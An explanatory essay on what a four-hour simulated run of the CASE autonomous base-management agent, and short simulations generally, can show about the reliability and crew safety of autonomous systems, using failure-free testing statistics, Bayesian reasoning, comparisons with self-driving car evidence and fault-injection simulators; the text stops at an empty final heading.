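# What Short Simulated Runs Can Show About the Safety of Autonomous Systems With People Aboard

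## The four-hour simulated base and the claims it might support

Engineers who write software to run life support, power or vehicles for people usually test it in simulation before anyone's life depends on it. A simulated run is one continuous operation of an autonomous system against a software model of its surroundings. Such runs are cheap and endanger nobody, but they are often much shorter than the job the system will eventually do. Autonomy of this kind matters a lot in spaceflight because a crew at Mars may wait up to 40 minutes for a reply from Earth, as The London Economic noted, and cannot count on ground controllers for quick help.

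In November 2018 one such run made the news. Pete Bonasso, an artificial intelligence researcher at TRACLabs, a Texas company that builds software for NASA, published an article in the journal *Science Robotics* about an agent called CASE. *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* (Choi, 2018) reported that CASE had managed a simulated planetary base for about four hours. Bonasso was inspired by HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and much of the coverage therefore dwelt on whether CASE might turn on its crew. A more practical question is what four successful hours in a simulation can show about a system that will have real people inside it.

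### How CASE works

The fullest technical description is *CASE*, a paper by Bonasso, Hart and colleagues for i-SAIRAS 2018, a symposium on artificial intelligence and robotics in space. In the paper, the name stands for "cognitive architecture for space exploration" (press accounts end it with "space agents"). An architecture here is an arrangement of software components and the interfaces between them.

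CASE has three layers. The bottom layer is control software that runs continuously and connects to hardware such as a robot's hands and cameras. The middle layer holds step-by-step procedures for routine jobs like connecting power to batteries, starting the oxygen generator or sending out a rover. The top layer is an automated planner that takes the day's goals, selects and orders the procedures that will achieve them, and reschedules when something goes wrong.

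The procedure layer uses PRIDE, which *Procedure Automation* (Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, 2018) describes as software for writing and executing electronic procedures for NASA spacecraft and habitats. A procedure can run fully automatically or mix automatic steps with steps for a person. When a task is ready, the planner passes it to a small program that starts the matching procedure in PRIDE. PRIDE's execution software sends commands to the equipment, records the new state of the base and reports success or failure to the planner. The planner updates the plan and releases the next tasks, or builds a new plan if the step failed.

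All of this depends on a shared record of the base. CASE keeps that record in an ontology server, a database of the objects in the base and the relations among them, with rules for drawing conclusions. In Choi's example, if someone moves a toolbox from the equipment locker to the crew quarters, the server infers that every tool inside has moved too. Bonasso and colleagues started from an existing ontology of the International Space Station and added rovers and the other equipment of a planetary base.

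Crew members can also type or speak to CASE in ordinary English. The dialogue manager matches phrases in a sentence to concepts in the ontology and prompts the user to clarify when a match is ambiguous. For example, a user who asks where "the rover" is on a base with two rovers gets a list to choose from. According to Choi, CASE carries out a plan only after sharing it with people and getting their agreement. The protection this last safeguard gives depends on how well people check what they approve.

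### The simulated base and the demonstration

The base in the i-SAIRAS paper has a crew of six, each qualified for certain roles such as life support, robotics or work outside in a spacesuit. Solar panels charge batteries, and the batteries feed the habitat through converter units and a panel of switches. A two-armed robot makes the electrical connections while a crew member oversees it. The habitat has systems for internal thermal control, carbon dioxide removal and oxygen generation.

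The team simulated the life support with BioSim, which *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research* (Kortenkamp and Bell, 2003) had introduced as a stand-in for both the hardware and the crew. BioSim was part of a larger test bed that another team had built to study how people supervise automation.

The demonstration plan has ten tasks. One supplies power to a converter unit for the habitat. Three charge a rover and guide it to two locations. Another three close the switches that feed the thermal control system and then activate it, and the final three do the same for carbon dioxide removal. The plan assigns the work, some of it in parallel, to four crew members according to their qualifications. For example, Mike connects the power for carbon dioxide removal, but only James may activate the system. The plan omits oxygen generation, although the model includes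 it.

A user selects the tasks, assigns people to them, has the planner generate the plan and then clicks to execute it. The system then runs to the end on its own, except for some manual steps in the procedures. For example, if the robot has trouble gripping a knob on the switch panel, a crew member can adjust the grasp by hand and let the automation continue.

This is a start-up sequence that exercises the planner, the procedures, the ontology and the robot together. Integrating them is a real achievement, but the sequence gives little information about hours of steady operation. Bonasso and colleagues do not say how long it took, and nothing in their paper establishes that it was the four-hour run in Science Robotics.

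They also tested what happens when parts of CASE itself fail. The planner, ontology and dialogue software ran on a MacBook Pro, and PRIDE and the simulations ran on a Linux workstation. Each computer had a process manager, which monitors the other processes and restarts any that stop, and a redundant copy of that manager. The testers deliberately killed processes one at a time to see how the system responded, which is a form of fault injection.

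Ordinary operating systems can easily restart a single process. Restarting CASE's processes is harder because they depend on one another, so the process managers keep a table of those dependencies. When the testers killed the ontology server, the managers shut down the planner, its display and the programs linking it to PRIDE, restarted the server, and then brought the rest back in order. The demonstrations also covered the loss of the PRIDE display process, a naming service that the planner uses for communication, and the process managers themselves. In one variation, the testers briefly froze the backup manager, shut down the main manager and the ontology server, and then unfroze the backup. The backup restored the main manager, which restored everything else.

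### Why restarting "from the top" fails on a real base

Bonasso and colleagues acknowledge that, although these recoveries bring back all the right processes, only PRIDE has a record of what happened before the failure. The planner has lost its place, and the ontology server has lost the current state of the base. The demonstration therefore restarts "from the top", which works because it is a demonstration.

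On an actual base, restarting the crashed software would not be enough to recover. Suppose the thermal control system has been running for two hours when the ontology server crashes. The process managers restore the software within moments, and the planner restarts the plan, including the task of activating thermal control. The activation procedure fails because the system is already on. The planner then fails the whole plan, in the paper's words, "without recourse".

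The system lacks checkpointing, the practice of saving a system's state regularly so that it can resume after a failure instead of starting over. Bonasso and colleagues write that the planner could replan from where it left off if it had saved the situation. The ontology server would need to write its states to storage periodically and reload them. The researchers left both changes for future work, along with a way to move processes to the second computer when the first loses power.

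The danger in this example is easy to overstate, because the thermal control system is still running and the paper describes a failed plan, with no suggestion that the air supply stops. A crew with good manual controls might lose only convenience, though a crew that had left the schedule to CASE, perhaps with another fault developing, would be worse off. The paper does not describe what happens to the life support equipment while its supervising software is stuck.

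The weakness is also hard to catch in a short run. There may be no crash, or a process may crash before anything important is switched on, in which case restarting it does no damage. The longer the base operates, the more chances there are for a crash and the more history a crash can erase. Engineers need to look for such duration-dependent failures, which become possible or more likely only after a system has run for a long time. In a simulation, the operator can unintentionally hide the problem by resetting the virtual base along with the software.

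Bonasso told Choi that his colleagues and NASA counterparts were not worried about CASE getting out of control, because "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do". This is a reasonable answer to the HAL scenario. The planner assembles plans from procedures that people have written, so a plan cannot contain a kind of action that nobody provided. Nothing in the published design would let CASE form a grudge or a secret goal.

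It is a much weaker argument for safety, and the restart problem is the counterexample. Every component there follows its programming. The process manager restarts its dependants in the right order, the planner issues the next task on its list, the procedure reports an error and the planner abandons the plan. The bad result comes from how these actions combine in a state of the base that the programmers had not yet provided for. A planner also puts procedures together in sequences that no programmer wrote out, and does so again after each fault, so a fixed list of permitted actions can still produce a very large number of situations.

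The remark would be weaker still if CASE developed as Bonasso hopes. He told The London Economic that he would like it to learn operations by watching people work in a practice base and memorising what they do. Its behaviour would then depend partly on what it had observed, so reading its program would no longer be enough to predict what it would do.

### Gaps in the published accounts

Bonasso called CASE a prototype with very narrow ability and said that "much needs to be done for it to run an actual base". The four-hour result is hard to assess because the conference paper and the press reports on the Science Robotics article give few details about the test.

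The CASE paper does not give the number of runs, so the four-hour run might be the only attempt, the best of several or a typical one. It is also unclear whether the four hours are clock time or simulated time. Kortenkamp and Bell reported that BioSim could simulate about 200 hours per second on a desktop computer in 2003, and at that rate four simulated hours take a fiftieth of a second. Clock time seems more likely because CASE's procedures involve robot movements and manual steps.

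The accounts also give no list of faults in the simulated base. Bonasso said that the planner can replan around gas leaks, broken motors and dust storms, but none of the accounts reports that CASE dealt with a leak or a broken motor during the four hours. All the failures in the i-SAIRAS paper were in CASE's own software. In their conclusions, Bonasso and colleagues claim autonomy for "nominal operations" and expect people and software together to handle the rest.

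The simulator allowed a fuller test. TRACLabs' *BioSim*, the company's page on the simulator, gives its objective as simulating a typical mission "with malfunctions and perturbations". Kortenkamp and Bell designed it so that a tester can introduce one or more malfunctions at any moment. Each can be temporary or permanent, at one of three levels of severity. A severe temporary malfunction in the drinking-water store is a large leak. A mild permanent one in the power system is the loss of a small part of a solar array, which the controller can only work around. Kortenkamp and Bell wrote that watching a control system in nominal conditions is not enough. By that standard, a four-hour run without reported malfunctions is an incomplete test, and so is a longer one.

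The accounts also lack pass criteria set in advance, such as how high carbon dioxide could rise or how many times a person could step in before the run counted as a failure. Without such criteria, "managed" might mean that every system stayed within limits throughout or only that the software kept running.

### What became of CASE

In 2018 Bonasso planned to bring CASE "piece by piece" into analogue missions, in which volunteers on Earth live and work as a space crew would. No report of CASE running such a mission, or later paper under its name, has been found. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, because TRACLabs' *Publications*, which runs to 2023, lists no later CASE paper but also omits the 2018 ones.

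Related work did continue. Debra Schreckenghost led the earlier study whose test bed CASE borrowed. *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload* (Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues, 2023) then compared different ways of dividing procedures between a crew and its software. The closest thing to a successor to CASE is an agent called ADAPT. Inknowvation's record of the NASA small-business award, *ADAPtive agenT Architecture*, shows that TRACLabs received about $125,000 for a first phase in 2021 and about $748,000 for a second phase that began in August 2022 and was planned to last two years. The proposal mentions "previous cognitive agent efforts" without naming CASE.

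Unlike CASE, ADAPT relies on machine learning, and its users can retrain it during a mission as new data come in. TRACLabs says it wants the agent to improve over time and not degrade. A prelaunch test would therefore cover only the initial version, because the crew may be using a different one a year later.

### Terms for weighing a test

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is about harm to people, whether or not the system is doing its job. A planner that stops working may endanger no one if it leaves the air supply running. A system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a controller that carries out a dangerous procedure correctly every time. CASE's restart problem is certainly a reliability problem, but whether it is also a safety problem depends on what the equipment and the crew do while the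 planner is stuck.

Exposure is the total operating time, or the number of demands, over which failures could have appeared. Even within a single run, it differs by type of failure. For a fault that could occur at any moment, CASE's exposure is about four hours. For the restart problem, it is the number of times the software restarted while life support was already on, which is zero in a run without crashes. The length of a run can therefore make a test look more thorough than it was.

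An operational profile describes the conditions and demands a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The ten-task demonstration consists mostly of switching systems on, which would be a small part of the agent's job on a working base. Most systems there would already be on, and the agent would spend most of its time on monitoring, maintenance, repairs and changes of plan, with an occasional emergency. Repeating the demonstration a hundred times would therefore give good evidence about start-ups but little about the rest of the job.

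Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches the real system in the respects that matter to the claim. BioSim's makers were open about its simplifications. It models processes that turn one resource into another, such as carbon dioxide into water and methane, but not individual valves or pumps. Manders, Bell and colleagues (2005) explain in *Multi-scale modeling of advanced life support systems* that it advances in fixed steps of one hour and that resource levels stay constant within each step. The published accounts do not specify whether the team kept that setting in 2018. If it did, the air and water levels were updated only four times in four simulated hours, and the simulator could not realistically reproduce a pressure drop that becomes dangerous within ten minutes.

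Timing is another difficulty. When Manders and colleagues connected BioSim to a more detailed model of a water recovery system, the detailed model paused until new instructions arrived, so a slow controller was at no disadvantage. They warned that planning time may matter in reality, above all when a fault demands a quick response. Because CASE has a planner at its centre, it would matter whether a simulation represented this time realistically.

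BioSim's time steps still suit questions about whether a base will run short of water over many months. To make claims about actual equipment, engineers need evidence that the model matches how it behaves. *The Virtual Habitat* (2015) describes V-HAB, a simulator whose developers validated it against ground tests and flight data from the International Space Station.

### Three claims of rising strength

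The most modest conclusion someone might draw from the CASE run is that the parts can work together. A single success is strong support for this claim, because the claim is only about what is possible. If the planner, the procedures, the ontology and the simulated equipment exchanged the right messages for four hours, then they can do so. The i-SAIRAS demonstration supports the same conclusion in more detail, because its tasks and components are named. The conclusion still extends only to the combinations the team tried. The demonstration plan did not include oxygen generation, and recovery from a crash worked only if the base could also start again.

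A stronger claim is that the system will last the mission. An expedition of two and a half years runs for about 22,000 hours, over which software crashes, equipment wears out, stores run down and the crew changes its plans. Supporting this claim requires many more hours of operation, under an operational profile that resembles the mission, on equipment that can age or a model that represents ageing. Long tests were feasible, since the same research group had already run life-support controllers on real hardware for months at a time. How far failure-free hours can support such a claim is partly a statistical question, but the restart problem is enough to show that CASE as described in 2018 was not ready for it. Its developers had found that it could not properly resume after the crash of one process, which is an ordinary event.

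The strongest claim is that the system is safe with people present. A system could last the whole mission and still injure someone, so endurance alone does not establish this claim. The evidence also has to cover rare and dangerous situations, what the equipment does when the agent fails, and how the people behave. BioSim's crew members follow a schedule, breathe, eat, drink and produce waste, but they do not make the mistakes a tired astronaut might, such as approving a plan without reading it or misunderstanding a warning.

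The coverage of CASE reports no measurement of crew safety. The closest it comes is a line in ScienceAlert that "zero virtual astronauts" came to a bad end, which was the reporter's joke about HAL. Even if the team had measured survival, four hours would have been an easy test, because the virtual astronauts would have survived with the carbon dioxide removal system switched off. BioSim's default crew cabin in 2003 held about 1,550 cubic metres of air. By a common rule of thumb, a person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so six people would add about one kilogram in four hours. That would raise the concentration in the cabin from about 0.04 to 0.08 percent, a normal level for an occupied office. The size of CASE's habitat is unpublished, but even at a tenth of that volume the concentration would stay below half a percent, a level space station crews have lived with.

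## What failure-free hours prove

Suppose CASE had no failures in its four hours, by whatever standard its developers would have chosen. Statistics can turn that result into an upper limit on the system's failure rate, but a very loose one because the test was so short. The same arithmetic gives the number of failure-free hours a crewed mission would need.

### The upper bound from a clean test

The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, so that the system is as likely to fail in its thousandth hour as in its first. If it fails on average λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. At 0.1 failures per hour, a four-hour run has a 67 percent chance of having no failures. At 0.5 per hour, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

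A clean run cannot reveal λ, but it does make high values implausible. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty. That rate is the 95 percent upper bound:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

After four hours without a failure, the bound is 0.75 failures per hour, or one every 80 minutes. Simon Burton, a director of vehicle safety at Bosch, applied the same factor of three to automated cars in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He wrote that a developer must drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to claim an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions.

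Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 0.75 per hour. The unpublished number of CASE runs matters because a team that tried 20 four-hour runs with a system failing every 80 minutes on average would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one clean run to report.

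### What a 500-day mission would require

Planners of a 500-day (12,000-hour) mission might want a 99 percent chance that the autonomous system never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that could kill the crew. This illustrative target is lenient, since it accepts a one percent chance of disaster from a single system. Solving e^(−12,000λ) = 0.99 gives a maximum failure rate of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in 1.2 million hours. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, testers would have to see about 3.6 million hours without a failure, which is 408 years of continuous running or roughly 300 complete missions. After the four-hour run, the upper bound is about 900,000 times the target rate.

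Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, published a more extreme version of this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

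The base is an easier case in two ways. First, its 500-day target falls in the range Butler and Finelli classed as moderate, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. They classed rates below 10⁻⁷ as "ultrareliability". Second, software is easy to copy when its surroundings are simulated. Three hundred copies of an agent, each running a full 500-day mission, would supply the 3.6 million hours.

Simulated time can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this helps with their one-in-a-billion target, assuming that each test input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs per second in service needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs about 32 years, and one that receives an input every day needs 16 months. They warned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and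 that checking each answer also takes time. CASE's occasional planning looks more like these systems than its continuous control does.

For a simulated base, then, the number of hours needed is large but perhaps achievable. Showing that those hours resemble real ones is much harder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly says that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible if engineers can automate the tests or have high confidence that the simulation is realistic.

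### The Bayesian version

Mission planners may care less about an upper bound than about the chance that the system will complete its next period of work without failing. They can calculate that chance directly with Bayesian statistics, but they need a prior, which describes what someone believed about the failure rate before the test. The test result then updates the prior.

One simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t clean hours, the updated distribution for λ is t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving T more hours over that distribution gives

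∫ e^(−λT) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + T)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. After four clean hours, the chance of four more is therefore one half. The chance of lasting another 91 days, or 2,184 hours, is 4/2,188, which is about 0.18 percent.

| Failure-free hours | 95% upper bound, failures per hour | Chance of 12,000 more clean hours, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.03% |
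| 4,000 | 0.00075 | 25% |
| 12,000 | 0.00025 | 50% |
| 1.2 million | 0.0000025 | 99% |
| 3.6 million | 0.00000084 | 99.7% |

The two methods require different amounts of testing because they establish different things. Showing a 99 percent chance of completing the mission, averaged over all the failure rates that remain plausible, takes about 1.2 million hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate itself is low enough to give that chance is a stronger result, and it takes 3.6 million hours.

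The 0.18 percent mostly reflects the prior, so it should not be read as a forecast that CASE would almost certainly fail within three months. The prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible. A rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour is then as likely as one between zero and one, so the low rates that any working system must have get almost no weight before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same formula and called this prior "rather unrealistic". They had first tried another way to represent total ignorance, but it gave no usable prediction when the data contained no failures.

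The result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an engineer's experience with similar software persuades her as much as 1,000 failure-free hours would. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the four-hour run would raise her estimate of the chance of 91 failure-free days only from 31.4 to 31.5 percent. Her final estimate would be about 170 times the one from the uniform prior.

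Littlewood and Strigini made this point with a larger example. A system is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failure in testing. In one of the most favourable cases, testers could conclude that it meets the requirement only if they had already given it a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours. The test would raise that to 50 percent. Other priors that lead to the same conclusion require even greater initial confidence in the system.

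This was a serious problem for the industries Littlewood and Strigini had in mind. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that they wrote their earlier paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. The requirement was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But there was no evidence to confirm that a system met it, so the aviation guidance of the time set no numerical target for errors remaining in software after verification.

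### A thousand short runs and one long run

If the failure rate is constant, the upper bound on it depends only on the total number of failure-free hours. A thousand failure-free four-hour runs total 4,000 hours and give an upper bound of 0.00075 failures per hour, the same as one failure-free run of 4,000 hours. If the rate changes as the system runs, the two tests are no longer equivalent.

If the agent's log file filled its disk after 100 hours and the agent then stopped, the long run would fail on its fifth day. All thousand short runs would pass, and so would a million, because each covers only the first four hours of operation, however many hours they add up to.

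The difference is just as large for failures that become more likely gradually. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the time since the last start, a single 4,000-hour run is expected to produce a thousand times as many failures as a thousand four-hour runs. A tester who pooled the short runs would then be very confident about a failure rate that applies only to the first four hours after a start.

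A thousand four-hour runs have the advantage of testing a thousand start-ups rather than one, and they can begin from a thousand different situations. If none fails, they support 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of such runs would fail. Without the assumption of a constant failure rate, one clean 4,000-hour run shows only, with the same confidence, that at least 5 percent of such runs would succeed. The long run is mainly useful for ruling out faults that are certain to stop the system within 4,000 hours.

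Butler and Finelli noted a possible compromise for systems whose failure rate depends on how far the mission has progressed. Testers can put the system into a state typical of a given moment, feed it random inputs, and repeat this for every moment of interest. This takes even more testing than a constant failure rate would require, and the testers must know what the system's memory, stores and equipment look like on day 300. CASE would have been awkward to test this way in 2018 because it lacked checkpointing.

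### Where the other assumptions fail

Besides a constant rate, the bound assumes that runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Software easily breaks this condition. If a tester repeats CASE's ten-task demonstration with the same starting state and timings, the program will probably do the same thing each time, and a thousand repetitions will provide little more evidence than one. Even on the road, conditions persist from one mile to the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works through the case of an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent tests of an automated car. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence greatly changed the conclusions.

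The test must also follow the system's operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for a different one. Without such a method, a bound from start-up tasks can't be turned into one for repairs or emergencies.

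Finally, the bound assumes that testers notice every failure. If they detect only half, the bound doubles, and four hours without an observed failure cannot rule out a rate of 1.5 failures per hour. A schedule that looks sensible but slowly drains the batteries is harder to spot than a crash, particularly if the team never wrote down what counts as a failure. Burton listed the lack of clear pass criteria among the main difficulties in testing automated driving, since no specification describes the right behaviour in every situation.

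### Repairs and backups

Testers who find a failure normally fix it and carry on, but the hours before the fix may no longer count. According to Burton, testing has to start again after every change to the function or its environment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software.

A repair can introduce a new fault even when it seems to have improved the system, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to the damage a bad repair could do. They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards. A cautious alternative is to keep the old hours, count the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad give figures for this approach, using a uniform prior and a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency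 shutdown. To claim a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands, testers need 4,602 successes in a row. If one failure occurs along the way, the total rises to 9,229.

Each repair also tends to improve reliability less than the one before, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time between failures at that point. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over six repairs, and extended the trend to their one-in-a-billion target. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

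Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. With that assumption, the failure rate of a system with backups could be calculated instead of tested directly. For example, if three programs vote on each action and each fails once in a million executions, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of the same program failed together on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. CASE's backup process manager offers even less protection against design errors, because it is a copy of the main one and contains all the same bugs.

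### The same calculation for cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

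That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80 percent chance of showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, if they really are, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

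In an exchange on a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones objected to the small fleet behind the 400-year estimate for the 8.8 billion miles. He called the estimate "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass use, which is a different problem from judging a car already in mass use. Jones's point is fair for cars, which do reach the road in large numbers, but it is little help for a planetary base, since there may only ever be one and its crew could not wait for evidence from others.

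Another reply is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, noted that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from being fatal, so crashes may be the better measure. By his reading of the RAND figures, a hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year.

A base could use the same idea by counting carbon dioxide alarms, unplanned restarts or times the crew has to step in. If engineers knew that only one such event in a thousand would turn into a catastrophe, about 3,600 hours (five months) without any of these events would be enough for the 500-day target. But they would need separate evidence for that ratio. Four hours would still be far too short, because the bound on the rate of these lesser events would be the same 0.75 per hour.

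### Counting what engineers knew before the test

The calculations for cars do not include the work done before the vehicle starts driving, when its developers review the design, test the components and add safety systems. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count this earlier evidence without exaggerating it. The assessor makes one or two limited statements that she can defend, rather than supplying a full prior, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

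In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor gives a goal for the failure rate, ε, and her confidence θ that the system already meets it. She wants to show that the rate is below some less demanding limit, p. The worst case places all the good systems exactly at ε and all the bad ones just above p, where they are hardest to tell apart from acceptable ones. For small rates, the failure-free exposure n needed for 95 percent confidence then works out as

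n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND question. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million failure-free miles to show that it is at least as safe as they are, compared with RAND's 275 million. If she is only 10 percent confident, she needs 476 million. No amount of testing can justify a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because that was the original goal.

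For the 500-day mission, an assessor who starts with the same 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is a hundred times better than required needs about 103 years of testing instead of 408. But four failure-free hours would raise her confidence only from 90 percent to about 90.00003 percent. If she had started at 95 percent, she would need no testing under the formula, and the case for the system's safety would rest entirely on her reasons for that initial confidence.

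One possible justification for the 90 percent is a good record with similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, with no prior knowledge of the success rate, ten successes in ten projects give about a 92 percent chance that the next will succeed. But a project counts as a success only if its product met its reliability target, which developers seldom know, and the new project has to be similar to the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The equivalent on a base might be a small controller that keeps the air supply running whatever the planner does, which seems a more promising source of confidence than the agent itself.

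Salako and Muhammad's method also allows for the possibility that a program has no faults. If an assessor can defend a 90 percent probability that a program is fault-free, that belief alone supports roughly a 90 percent chance of completing a mission of any length. This argument does not apply to the 2018 version of CASE, because its developers had already described a fault in it.

Conservative assumptions can also increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad found that the uniform prior can be too optimistic, even though it looks pessimistic. They kept only the probability it gives to each of three ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst about the rest. This raised the number of failure-free demands needed in the earlier example from 4,602 to about 47,000.

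Earlier evidence also loses value quickly when the system changes. Zhao and colleagues considered a new version of a car whose predecessor had driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and at 80 percent, about 170 million. This would be a serious problem for an agent that learns during a mission, as TRACLabs intends ADAPT to do.

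### Showing that a system is not much worse

Kalra and Paddock said only that road tests would not be enough, but some coverage, such as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Prove That Autonomous Cars Are Safe*, reported that confirming safety would take hundreds of billions of kilometres. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, thinks their RAND calculation addresses the wrong question. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017), he argues that the aim should be to decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers. A teenager gets a licence after a very basic test, even though new drivers have a worse record than experienced ones, and loses it only after evidence of bad driving. Templeton would treat cars similarly, with developers releasing them under close tracking after simulation and supervised driving, and withdrawing them if accidents were too frequent.

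Kalra and Paddock had mentioned a test of this kind, which requires fewer miles. Showing that a car is at most twice as deadly as human drivers takes half as many failure-free miles, about 137 million. Showing that it is at most ten times as deadly takes 27.5 million. The reduction comes entirely from accepting more risk. On the 500-day mission, allowing ten times the risk would cut the testing from 408 years to 41 but permit almost a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

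Templeton's argument is stronger on what happens after release. A hundred cars running day and night at RAND's speed cover 60,000 miles a day, so if they were a hundred times deadlier than human drivers, they would kill someone about every 15 days. Their developer would find out quickly and could take them off the road. Software updates make this approach more attractive because, as Templeton notes, no version stays in use long enough to collect hundreds of millions of miles.

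A base on Mars lacks most of what this approach depends on. It has no established human record to serve as a benchmark and no fleet to reveal problems early, and the crew cannot leave while engineers investigate. If the agent's rate of catastrophic failure were a hundred times too high, the crew would have a 63 percent chance of suffering one within the 500 days, quite possibly with no earlier one to warn them. Any warning would have to come from lesser failures, so engineers would need to decide before launch which ones to count and how many to tolerate.

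## Simulations designed to find failures

The calculations for failure-free testing assume that testers start the system and wait to see whether it fails. In a simulation, testers can instead break equipment, pick difficult situations and make rare events common. Four hours of this can reveal far more than four hours of routine operation, although the results are harder to interpret.

### Breaking equipment on purpose

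In fault injection, the tester introduces a chosen fault at a chosen moment and records whether the system detects the fault, what it does and whether it recovers. CASE's developers tested their own software this way by killing its processes. On a base, equipment faults matter just as much as software faults.

In *HabSim*, Azimi, Lund and colleagues describe a simulated lunar base they built for this kind of test. Users can cause six types of disruption: micrometeorite strikes, fires, moonquakes, airlock leaks, coolant leaks in the nuclear power system and sensor failures. Together, these can damage 28 components, such as fans, power converters and the base's structure.

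In the team's sample scenario, a micrometeorite hits the base 500 seconds into the run. It pierces the protective layer of lunar soil and the structure underneath, and debris wrecks two power converters and most of the battery cells. The simulator registers the damage a second later. At 600 seconds, an interior door closes to seal off the punctured half of the base. A repair robot then makes repairs in an order the user has set, starting with the battery cells. It patches the hole in the structure at 1,260 seconds and finishes the last repair at 2,900 seconds.

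It makes sense to repair the batteries before the hole, because the life support system needs extra power while air is escaping, and one of the broken converters carried the nuclear supply. A tester could put an agent like CASE in charge of the repairs and see whether it works out this order, even though it may look like a mistake. A run without failures would not test this, however long it lasted.

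Fault injection can also quickly reveal some failures that would otherwise take a long time to appear. To reproduce CASE's restart problem, a tester could switch on thermal control, kill the ontology server and leave the simulated equipment running. The failure should appear within minutes. But the tester has to think of combining those two events, and the number of combinations grows quickly. HabSim's 28 components make 378 pairs of faults and 3,276 sets of three. The *HabSim v6.3 User Manual* (2024), from RETHi, the institute behind the simulator, limits a run to 2,500 seconds. If every run lasted that long, one computer working in real time would need about 11 days for all the pairs and 95 days for the sets of three, without varying the timing or severity of the faults.

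These tests measure how well a system copes after a fault occurs. If an agent mishandles five out of 100 simulated coolant leaks, the testers still need to know how often real leaks occur to estimate the risk to a crew.

### Deciding which situations to cover

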